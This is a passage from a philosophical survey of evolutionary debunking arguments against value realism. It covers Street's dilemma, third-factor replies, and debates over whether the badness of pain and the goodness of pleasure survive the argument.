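This makes her argument unlike ordinary debunking, but it doesn't refute her, because she asks what follows if realism is true and then rejects realism. The observation is a bigger problem for people who want to debunk only their opponents' values. Singer, for instance, distrusts traditional views about abortion and suicide because Christianity shaped them, but Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have called Singer's own utilitarianism a leftover of Christian morality. The brother is in a better position because he can accept the musical standards he shares with his sister and claim only that she would have enjoyed the performance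 even if it hadn't met them.

Another common reply is that selection also shaped our eyes, so the argument would discredit sight too. Street has a good answer. To explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that a predator was coming, we have to mention predators, because an ancestor who failed to notice one might be eaten. The best explanation of our beliefs about our surroundings therefore includes the things those beliefs are about. She thinks the best explanation of our values does not include independent values.

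Logic and arithmetic are less straightforward, because numbers, unlike predators, can't harm anyone. An ancestor who saw three lions enter a cave and two come out was safer if she believed that one was left. We can't explain why this belief helped her without doing the same subtraction ourselves, so knowing where arithmetical beliefs come from probably doesn't undermine them either. Abstract principles about evidence are more vulnerable, including the principle that we should give up beliefs whose causes don't track the truth. The truth of this principle doesn't seem to cause anyone to believe it, so if it applied to everything, it would apply to itself. Street thinks her dilemma extends to realism about reasons for belief. This is consistent, but realists who find her argument compelling may then have to give up more than their realism about value.

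### Third-factor replies

Some moral realists accept that natural selection didn't favor beliefs about value for being true, but give what is called a third-factor reply, which holds that a further fact connects the values selection favored with what is good. Similarly, two clocks can agree without either controlling the other if both were set by the same radio signal. David Enoch's version assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. He argues that because selection led our ancestors to value what helped them survive, many of the things they came to value were good.

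*The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, by Rossi and Tappolet, applies the evolutionary debunking argument to feelings. Sentimental realism holds that we understand concepts such as "admirable" only through emotions such as admiration, and that whether something is admirable is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. Rossi and Tappolet also hold that emotions are perceptions of these facts. This view is clearly threatened if natural selection shaped our emotions without regard to value.

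Rossi and Tappolet first challenge the debunker to show that a match between emotions and values would be a coincidence. The debunker can't do this by listing emotions we know are mistaken, because she says we have no independent way to identify them. She could say that selection would have given us the same emotions whatever the facts about value were. Rossi and Tappolet reply that, according to recent work in epistemology, a belief can be knowledge even if the person would still have held it had it been false.

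Rossi and Tappolet's own argument uses well-being as the further fact. They claim that, more often than not, what helps people survive and reproduce also contributes to their well-being. A fear of snakes, for example, kept people alive, and people have to be alive to do well. Selection therefore favoured emotions that mostly promote well-being. Rossi and Tappolet also claim that things that really are joyful tend to be good for people, and things that really are fearsome or disgusting tend to be bad for them. So if emotions were accurate, they would usually promote well-being. They admit that it would be a fallacy to infer from this that emotions which promote well-being are accurate. But they think accuracy may best explain why the emotions that selection favoured promote well-being.

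Critics charge that third-factor replies assume what is in doubt. Darwin imagined that if people had evolved to live like bees, sisters would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. These people could argue that killing brothers helps the hive, that whatever helps the hive is good, and that selection therefore gave them accurate values. If their argument fails, it is hard to see why ours succeeds, unless we already know that our values are right.

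Rossi and Tappolet reply that their assumptions come from the concept of well-being. Someone who denied that staying alive and avoiding fearsome things tend to benefit people would barely be talking about well-being. This answer is reasonable but limited. The people who live like bees might accept it and still hold that the good of the hive matters more than any individual's well-being, and nothing in the concept of well-being shows that they are wrong.

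The argument is also weak because inaccurate emotions can promote well-being. A walker who fears every snake is safer than one who fears only those she can identify as venomous, even if most of the snakes she meets are harmless. Natural selection could therefore have favored a fear of snakes that is usually mistaken. In this case, caution explains why the emotion benefits us at least as well as accuracy does.

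Even if the reply works, it does little to help the woman. Rossi and Tappolet, following Enoch, need only show that emotions are right more often than not. If a feeling is right 51% of the time, whether its object is good or bad, the likelihood ratio is about 1.04, so the feeling is hardly any evidence. They hope reasoning will improve on this by removing inconsistencies and known sources of bias. The link with survival is also much more plausible for fear and disgust than for admiration of a cellist's phrasing.

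### Checking feelings without feelings

The woman can test her delight without relying on anyone's feelings about music or deciding which performances are good. She can listen to recordings chosen at random from concert halls, school orchestras and beginners' lessons, without knowing which is which. If they all delight her equally, her delight can't distinguish good playing from bad.

It is harder for a listener to show that her delight tracks merit than to show that it doesn't. If some recordings delight her and others don't, she is responding to something, but it may not be merit. To show that it is, she would need to know which performances are good, and she or someone else would probably have to judge that by how the music made them feel. A test can therefore show that a feeling is unreliable without relying on other feelings, but it seems that no test can show that a feeling is reliable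 without them.

Rossi and Tappolet describe how people correct their feelings by comparing their reactions at different times and with other people's, and by learning to allow for the effects of tiredness, drugs and bias. But they recognise that the debunker will say that if most of the original feelings are wrong, the corrected ones will be too.

Sight has a similar problem. A man who doubts his eyes can measure a table with a ruler, but he has to look at the ruler. He can feel the table's edge, but then he relies on touch. Nobody can check all the senses without relying on at least one of them. If this circularity discredited a source of belief, we would have to give up sight as well as feelings.

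Sight still differs from our sense of value in important ways. Touch and sight work separately, and a man who misjudges a step will fall whatever he expected. We also know a good deal about how eyes work and why natural selection made them fairly accurate. Scientists relied on their eyes to learn this, so the support is circular. But they could have found that sight was useful without being accurate, which is roughly what Street says about our sense of value.

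Feelings can also give each other some independent support. Suppose the performance delights both the woman and a stranger whose delight is as good a guide as hers was in the original example. If only the quality of the playing connects their reactions, the likelihood ratios multiply to 9 and they should be 90% confident that it was good. But if the same teacher trained them to react alike, the stranger's delight may add nothing. A listener from another musical tradition would help to rule out the influence of the woman's family, but no human listener can rule out the influence of human evolution in this way.

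Parfit similarly argued that if evolution would have given everyone a certain attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. White imagines a party whose host admits only people who hold a certain belief. The guests' agreement is no evidence about whether the belief is true, although each of them may have arrived with good reasons for it. Tim Mulgan suspects that a similar selection has happened among philosophers. Most of them think the experience machine refutes hedonism, but students who find the example unconvincing may be less likely to become philosophers.

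In all these cases, the feeling's weight as evidence seems to depend on whether anything explains how it could have come to fit its object. Schechter thinks that learning about a mental state's origins debunks it by making such an explanation less plausible. Merely finding an irrelevant cause doesn't do this. He once went to his fridge because he was a little hungry and noticed that the bulb had burned out. His hunger had nothing to do with the bulb, but he still saw that it was out. Careful teachers would explain how the woman came to hear good playing as good, whereas after indiscriminate praise she would be right only by luck. To answer Street, a realist needs such an explanation for human feelings in general, and third-factor replies provide one only by relying on some of the values in question.

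Kahane notes the odd implication that someone could gain or lose justification for her values just by changing her mind about metaethics. Whether the brother's story or Street's argument should reduce the woman's confidence depends partly on which of the five accounts is true.

| Account of value | What the brother's story threatens | What the evolutionary argument threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings are the source of value | Not her access to an independent fact, though she may find that her delight fails standards she accepts | Very little, since her attitudes help to settle what is valuable however she came by them |
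| Value is the power to produce a feeling under the right conditions | Her belief that she was listening under those conditions, if they exclude feelings that depend on praise | Little, unless the choice of conditions is supposed to match an independent value |
| Value is what deserves a feeling | Her confidence that she can tell what deserves admiration | A great deal if the standards of fit are independent of human beings, and less if they come from human concerns |
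| Emotions are perceptions of value | Her claim to have perceived merit, if any cello playing would have delighted her | The reliability of emotions in general, if the values they present are independent of us |
| Pleasure and pain are themselves good and bad | Nothing about the goodness of her pleasure, which was never evidence about the cellist | The belief that pleasure is good and pain bad whatever attitude anyone takes to them |

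## Whether the badness of pain survives the evolutionary argument

Someone who accepts every step of Street's argument against value realism may still be unable to doubt that a migraine is bad. Yet few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution. Street asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. Such a creature would leave few descendants, so if natural selection shaped any of our values, it shaped our view of pain.

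Realists can try to use this explanation themselves. Selection made injuries hurt because pain keeps animals away from what damages them. If pain is also bad by nature, selection has made us feel something that really is bad, and there is no coincidence left to explain. Street answers with a second dilemma, the Pain Dilemma. She considers only whether someone's pain gives *that person* a reason to stop it, because if realism fails there, it is unlikely to succeed for other people's reasons to stop it.

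### The Pain Dilemma

The dilemma depends on what pain is. Street suggests that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it to count in favour of whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it. This reaction can be as primitive as a felt push to get away, so a bear can be in pain. She compares "pain" to "Juliet's beloved", which refers to Romeo alone, although he is her beloved only because she loves him. Likewise, "pain" refers to the sensation, but the sensation is a pain only because the creature reacts to it in this way.

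Suppose a realist rejects this definition and says that pain is a bare sensation, which someone could in principle enjoy. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg whose medicine stops the sensation from bothering him. A second drug then makes him like it, as people like the feeling of a massage. He still has good reasons to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk. But the realist has to make the implausible claim that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it, and that he is wrong to count losing it as a small drawback of recovery.

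Street's original dilemma also returns if people could have enjoyed these sensations. Selection would then explain why nearly everyone hates them, whether or not they are bad, and it would be a coincidence if they were also bad independently of people's attitudes toward them.

If the realist accepts the definition instead, the coincidence disappears, because nobody can be in pain without being averse to it. But then pain is bad partly because we are averse to it, so its badness depends on an evaluative attitude. Street does not deny that pain is bad. She thinks breaking a bone is bad because we take it to be bad and this judgement holds up when we test it against our other values.

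### Feeling pain without minding it

We usually can't separate a painful sensation from our reaction to it just by attending to the pain. Street points out that Juliet could not separate the sight of Romeo's dead body from her grief either, although the two are different things. Pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition, seems to separate the painful sensation from the reaction to it.

In *Subjectivists Should Say*, Hawkins describes how patients with this condition react to being burned or pricked with a needle. They can say exactly where the pain is, whether it is sharp, dull or burning, and whether it is getting stronger. But they don't grimace, tense up or pull away, and they sometimes smile or laugh. They see no reason to avoid what is happening to them.

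Hawkins thinks that their experience is not bad in itself, though the burn may harm them. This fits Street's claim that a bare sensation isn't bad. But Hawkins thinks they have lost the unpleasantness of pain, much as Hewitt says of patients on morphine. She regards this unpleasantness as part of how an experience feels, not as an attitude towards it. They still call the sensation "pain" because they remember similar sensations that were unpleasant.

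She distinguishes unpleasantness from attitudes partly because of newborn babies. Babies under about three months old don't seem to have concepts yet, so it isn't clear that they have attitudes towards their sensations, but their pain is surely bad for them.

If Hawkins is right about unpleasantness, realists have an option that Street's dilemma seems to leave out. They can say that pain is a sensation together with a felt unpleasantness, and that the unpleasantness makes it bad. They can then agree that the man with the broken leg has no reason to get rid of his sensation, because the drugs have removed the bad part. Hawkins does not go quite this far, since she thinks an unpleasant experience isn't bad for someone who likes or values it.

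Street could reply that a baby's urge to escape pain already counts as an attitude, because her use of the term includes primitive felt urges. Cases of pain asymbolia can't settle whether unpleasantness *is* such an urge or causes it, because the patients seem to lack both the unpleasantness and the urge.

### Independent of judgement or of feeling

Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that the Pain Dilemma conflates four states of mind: disliking a sensation, feeling moved to avoid it, taking it to be a reason for action, and taking it to be bad. The last two are beliefs or close to beliefs, and animals without concepts can suffer, so neither can be necessary for pain. Disliking a sensation, and perhaps being moved to avoid it, may well be necessary. But Skarsaune thinks realists never meant to say that value is independent of states like these.

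He cites Thomas Nagel, who held that physical pain involves an involuntary aversion and treated its badness as a clear example of objective value. Derek Parfit likewise held that our dislike of some sensations helps to make them painful. Skarsaune takes realism about pain to mean that someone in pain who judges that it isn't bad is mistaken, with perhaps a few exceptions.

This reply assumes only the weaker kind of value realism, which lets value depend on what people feel but not on what they think. Street's argument works best against the stricter kind. A sceptic should grant Skarsaune that the badness of pain could depend on felt dislike without depending on anyone's opinion. But this doesn't explain how we know that disliked sensations are bad. Selection might have led us to believe that they are bad whether or not they are.

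Skarsaune replies by considering two possibilities. The first is that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Selection made our ancestors enjoy nourishing food, sex, status in their group and their children's welfare, and they came to value what they enjoyed. If so, those things would tend to be good because they were pleasant. Selection would have pushed people's values towards the truth without giving them any ability to detect it. This is a third-factor reply like Enoch's, with pleasure and pain in place of survival.

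Now suppose that pleasure isn't usually good or pain isn't usually bad. If pain isn't usually bad, stopping a headache is usually no reason to take an aspirin, and nobody has reason to prefer a root canal with anaesthetic to one without. Many of our values would then be wrong, however we acquired them. Skarsaune concludes that this consequence of realism is no objection to it.

He admits that selection may also have shaped our values in ways that have little to do with pleasure and pain, for example by making us return favours or distrust outsiders. He thinks these influences are weaker, since people often reject the resulting values. Christians are taught not to return ill for ill, and most people he knows reject the idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment.

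A sceptic can accept both of Skarsaune's conditional claims and still ask which condition is true. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that Skarsaune doesn't defend the belief that pain is bad. To defend it, we would have to rely on the belief the sceptic is questioning. Defenders of third-factor replies say this is legitimate, because we can't defend perception or mathematics without similar circularity. But a sceptic about value need not agree that our beliefs about pain deserve the same trust.

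### A by-product of introspection

Sinhababu defends the belief that pleasure is good, on the ground that introspection reveals the value of pleasure and pain. He replies to Street that selection favoured accurate introspection, because creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have failed to form useful beliefs about their surroundings and died without reproducing. On his account, the belief is a by-product of a reliable process, even though it was never useful in itself.

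Sinhababu's argument avoids Street's objection to by-products because it doesn't require a specialised ability to detect value. If he is right, he can accept that the evolutionary argument discredits other moral beliefs and still keep the belief that pain is bad.

His reply assumes that selection favoured accurate beliefs about experience, which is plausible for people but less clear for simpler animals. A deer that sees a wolf has to be right about the wolf, but it may not need any belief about what seeing a wolf is like.

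It also assumes that introspection can detect goodness. Kahane distinguishes knowing that you are in pain, or what the pain is like, from knowing that it is bad. Selection could have made us accurate about whether we are in pain and what it is like, and also disposed us to believe that it is bad. Kahane asks how we could be confident that this belief comes from introspection, free from any such influence, and a sceptic need not accept that it does.

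### Pain that hurts as much but isn't bad

Lee argues that the evolutionary argument cannot debunk the belief that pain is bad. To debunk a belief, he says, a critic must be able to conceive of people holding it even though it is false. For example, we can conceive of an ordinary cult leader whose brainwashed followers think he is great. In the case of pain, we would have to conceive of an experience that felt exactly like burning your hand but was not bad. Lee thinks this is inconceivable, because how the experience feels guarantees that it is bad. The critic therefore has to begin with a premise that Lee rejects.

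A nihilist will say that he can easily conceive of such an experience, because he thinks every burn is an example. Lee accepts that people who deny that pain is bad are not talking nonsense. He can still say that what the nihilist describes is impossible and that the nihilist has failed to notice this, as someone can miss an error in a long sum. The sceptic may then ask Lee to show where the mistake is. Lee's theory implies that there is one, but the sceptic need not accept the theory.

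Lee's account of what debunking requires is also doubtful. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that the thousandth decimal digit of pi is odd or even. The digit could not have been different. Learning that her belief came from a coin toss should still make her give it up, because the coin could easily have given her the wrong answer. So a belief's source can discredit it even when the belief could not have been false.

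Selection could not easily have left us believing that agony is good, so our belief about pain is less precarious than one based on a coin toss. But a sceptic will say that this is only because creatures that sought out agony would have died, whether or not agony is bad. Lee's reply gives people who already find the badness of pain evident in how it feels a reason not to be moved by the evolutionary argument, but it gives the sceptic no reason to find that badness evident.

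### Impartial benevolence without an account of the good

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have tried to use evolutionary debunking to defend utilitarianism, the view that we ought to produce as much well-being as possible. Their argument relies on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe".

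In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer extended Singer's earlier argument that natural selection explains why we favour ourselves and our families, but not why we would care impartially about strangers. They think we recognise by reasoning that we should be impartial, and that the ability to reason evolved because it solved other problems. They conclude that the evolutionary argument discredits utilitarianism's main rivals but not utilitarianism itself.

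Kahane grants all this for the sake of argument. But the principle implies only that if something is good for people, it matters equally whoever gets it. Utilitarians also need to know what *is* good for people, and most of them say that happiness is good and suffering bad. Selection can explain these beliefs at least as easily as partiality towards one's family.

If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, the views of the good life most likely to survive are unusual. Kahane mentions the ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths, celibate communion with God and a Nietzschean ideal of perfection that might even involve revelling in pain. Utilitarians who adopted such a view would be impartial, but few would want what it recommended.

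De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already replied that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, we can return to our other reasons for choosing between them. Kahane compares this to people who disagree about why their cult leader is so great and then discover that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them. They should not simply resume their disagreement, because they have lost their reason to think he is great at all.

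Kahane also argues that selection must have favoured partiality and beliefs about well-being together. A tendency to put your own children first is of little use unless you have some idea of what is good for them. If selection explains the partiality, it very probably also explains the belief that their pain is bad.

Kahane considers ways of saving the belief that pain is bad, but they would save partiality too. If we say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, other people will say it confirms that parents should favour their own children. If we may rely on our firmest convictions, many people may rely on equally firm convictions about favouring their families. Giving up realism would also protect the belief about pain, since pain's badness could then depend on our attitudes. But our attitudes are far from impartial, so strict impartiality would then be hard to defend.

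This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks an evolutionary origin discredits moral beliefs in general but wants an exception for pain. To answer it, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need a reason for the exception that doesn't also apply to partiality.

### Whether selection needed the belief

They offered one in 2014, in a passage that Jaquet (2018) quotes in *Evolution and utilitarianism*. They argued that pain already moves people to avoid it, so believing that it is bad would have given our ancestors no reproductive advantage. They contrast this with the belief that incest is wrong, which could have been useful because some people are tempted to commit incest.

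Jaquet doubts the contrast because most people already find incest disgusting and some people, such as masochists, are drawn to pain. He also points out that a belief can come from a process that doesn't track the truth even if the belief itself isn't useful. Selection might have favoured a hatred of pain, which might then have led people to believe that pain is bad.

Bramble (2017) tries to answer this version of the argument in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*. He agrees that the belief itself would have done little to help our ancestors survive, and might even have harmed them by making them focus on immediate relief when their children needed help. But he denies that selection must explain our hatred of pain.

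Bramble suggests that, contrary to the usual story, our earliest ancestors may have hated whatever pain they felt before injury became painful. A random mutation could then have made injury painful for some of them, who would have avoided it better than their rivals because they already hated pain. On this account, selection explains why injury is painful but not why creatures hate pain. A realist can say that they hate it because it is bad, and that its badness is obvious even to simple animals.

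Bramble admits that the hatred of pain and pain's connection with injury may instead have evolved together, because giving animals one feeling to hate took fewer resources than giving them a separate aversion to every danger. He accepts that this would debunk the belief that pain is bad. But he finds it implausible, because it implies that any feeling could have served this purpose, whereas pain seems to be *worth* hating.

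A sceptic need not accept this argument. If selection had attached a strong aversion to a neutral sensation, the result might well seem worth hating to the creatures that felt it. Patients with asymbolia apparently have the sensation of pain without finding it hateful. Bramble could reply that the unpleasantness is what deserves hatred, and that these patients don't feel it. But if finding something unpleasant already involves being averse to it, we don't need its badness to explain why creatures hate it. A very simple animal also seems unlikely to recognise an independent truth about value.

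Jaquet proposes a compromise in which moral truths are independent of our attitudes, but what is good for a person depends on that person's attitudes. On this view, pain is bad for us because we dislike it, but our duty to give everyone's pain equal weight doesn't depend on what anyone likes. Lee is attracted to a mixed theory that is almost the reverse, in which only the value of experiences is objective.

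Jaquet's reason for treating well-being differently comes from Peter Railton, who thought that nothing could be good for a person if it would not appeal to her even when she was rational and aware. We would need to know something about Charles Manson's desires to tell whether being a serial killer was good for him, but we don't need to know them to see that the murders were wrong. The compromise gives utilitarians a coherent way to keep both impartiality and the badness of pain. A sceptic can still ask how we could detect objective moral truths, and to accept the compromise would have to grant that reason reveals at least one of them.

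### Whether pleasure is as secure as pain

Street thinks the same dilemma applies to pleasure if we define it as a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes to count in favour of causing or prolonging it. Most replies are also meant to cover both pain and pleasure. But there are several reasons to be less confident about pleasure.

It takes a rare disorder, a drug or surgery for someone to feel the sensation of pain without aversion, but people can stop enjoying a taste much more easily. Seligman went off béarnaise sauce after one bout of illness. Such cases make it natural to think that a pleasant taste is good for someone only as long as she likes it.

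Skarsaune's account is also less secure here because it assumes that selection guided our ancestors largely through what they enjoyed. Berridge's experiments suggest that animals can want things they don't like. If selection sometimes made our ancestors pursue and value things without enjoying them, the goodness of pleasure would not make those values true.

The reply from introspection is strongest for severe pain, which even Schwitzgebel thinks we can recognise. Lee's claim about inconceivability is also harder to extend to pleasure. Many people find it easy to conceive of a pleasure that isn't good in any way, such as a torturer's, but fewer would say that an innocent person's agony isn't bad. The comparison is not entirely fair, since some people also think that a torturer's own pain isn't bad if he deserves it.

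Skarsaune doubts that religious ascetics disagree with the rest of us about pleasure. On his reading, Buddhists think it is bad because it helps bind people to an existence in which they go on suffering, and some Christian ascetics think it harms the soul. If so, they object to the effects of pleasure, not the feeling itself. He also lists what we would have to give up if pleasure weren't usually good, including the belief that people who enjoy opera have more reason to go than people who don't. It would be very odd if that belief were false, but less shocking than finding out that pain gave us no reason to avoid torture.

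A realist should therefore be somewhat less sure that the woman's enjoyment of the concert was good than that a migraine would have been bad. A subjectivist has less reason to treat the two differently, since the woman clearly liked the music and would just as clearly have hated the migraine.
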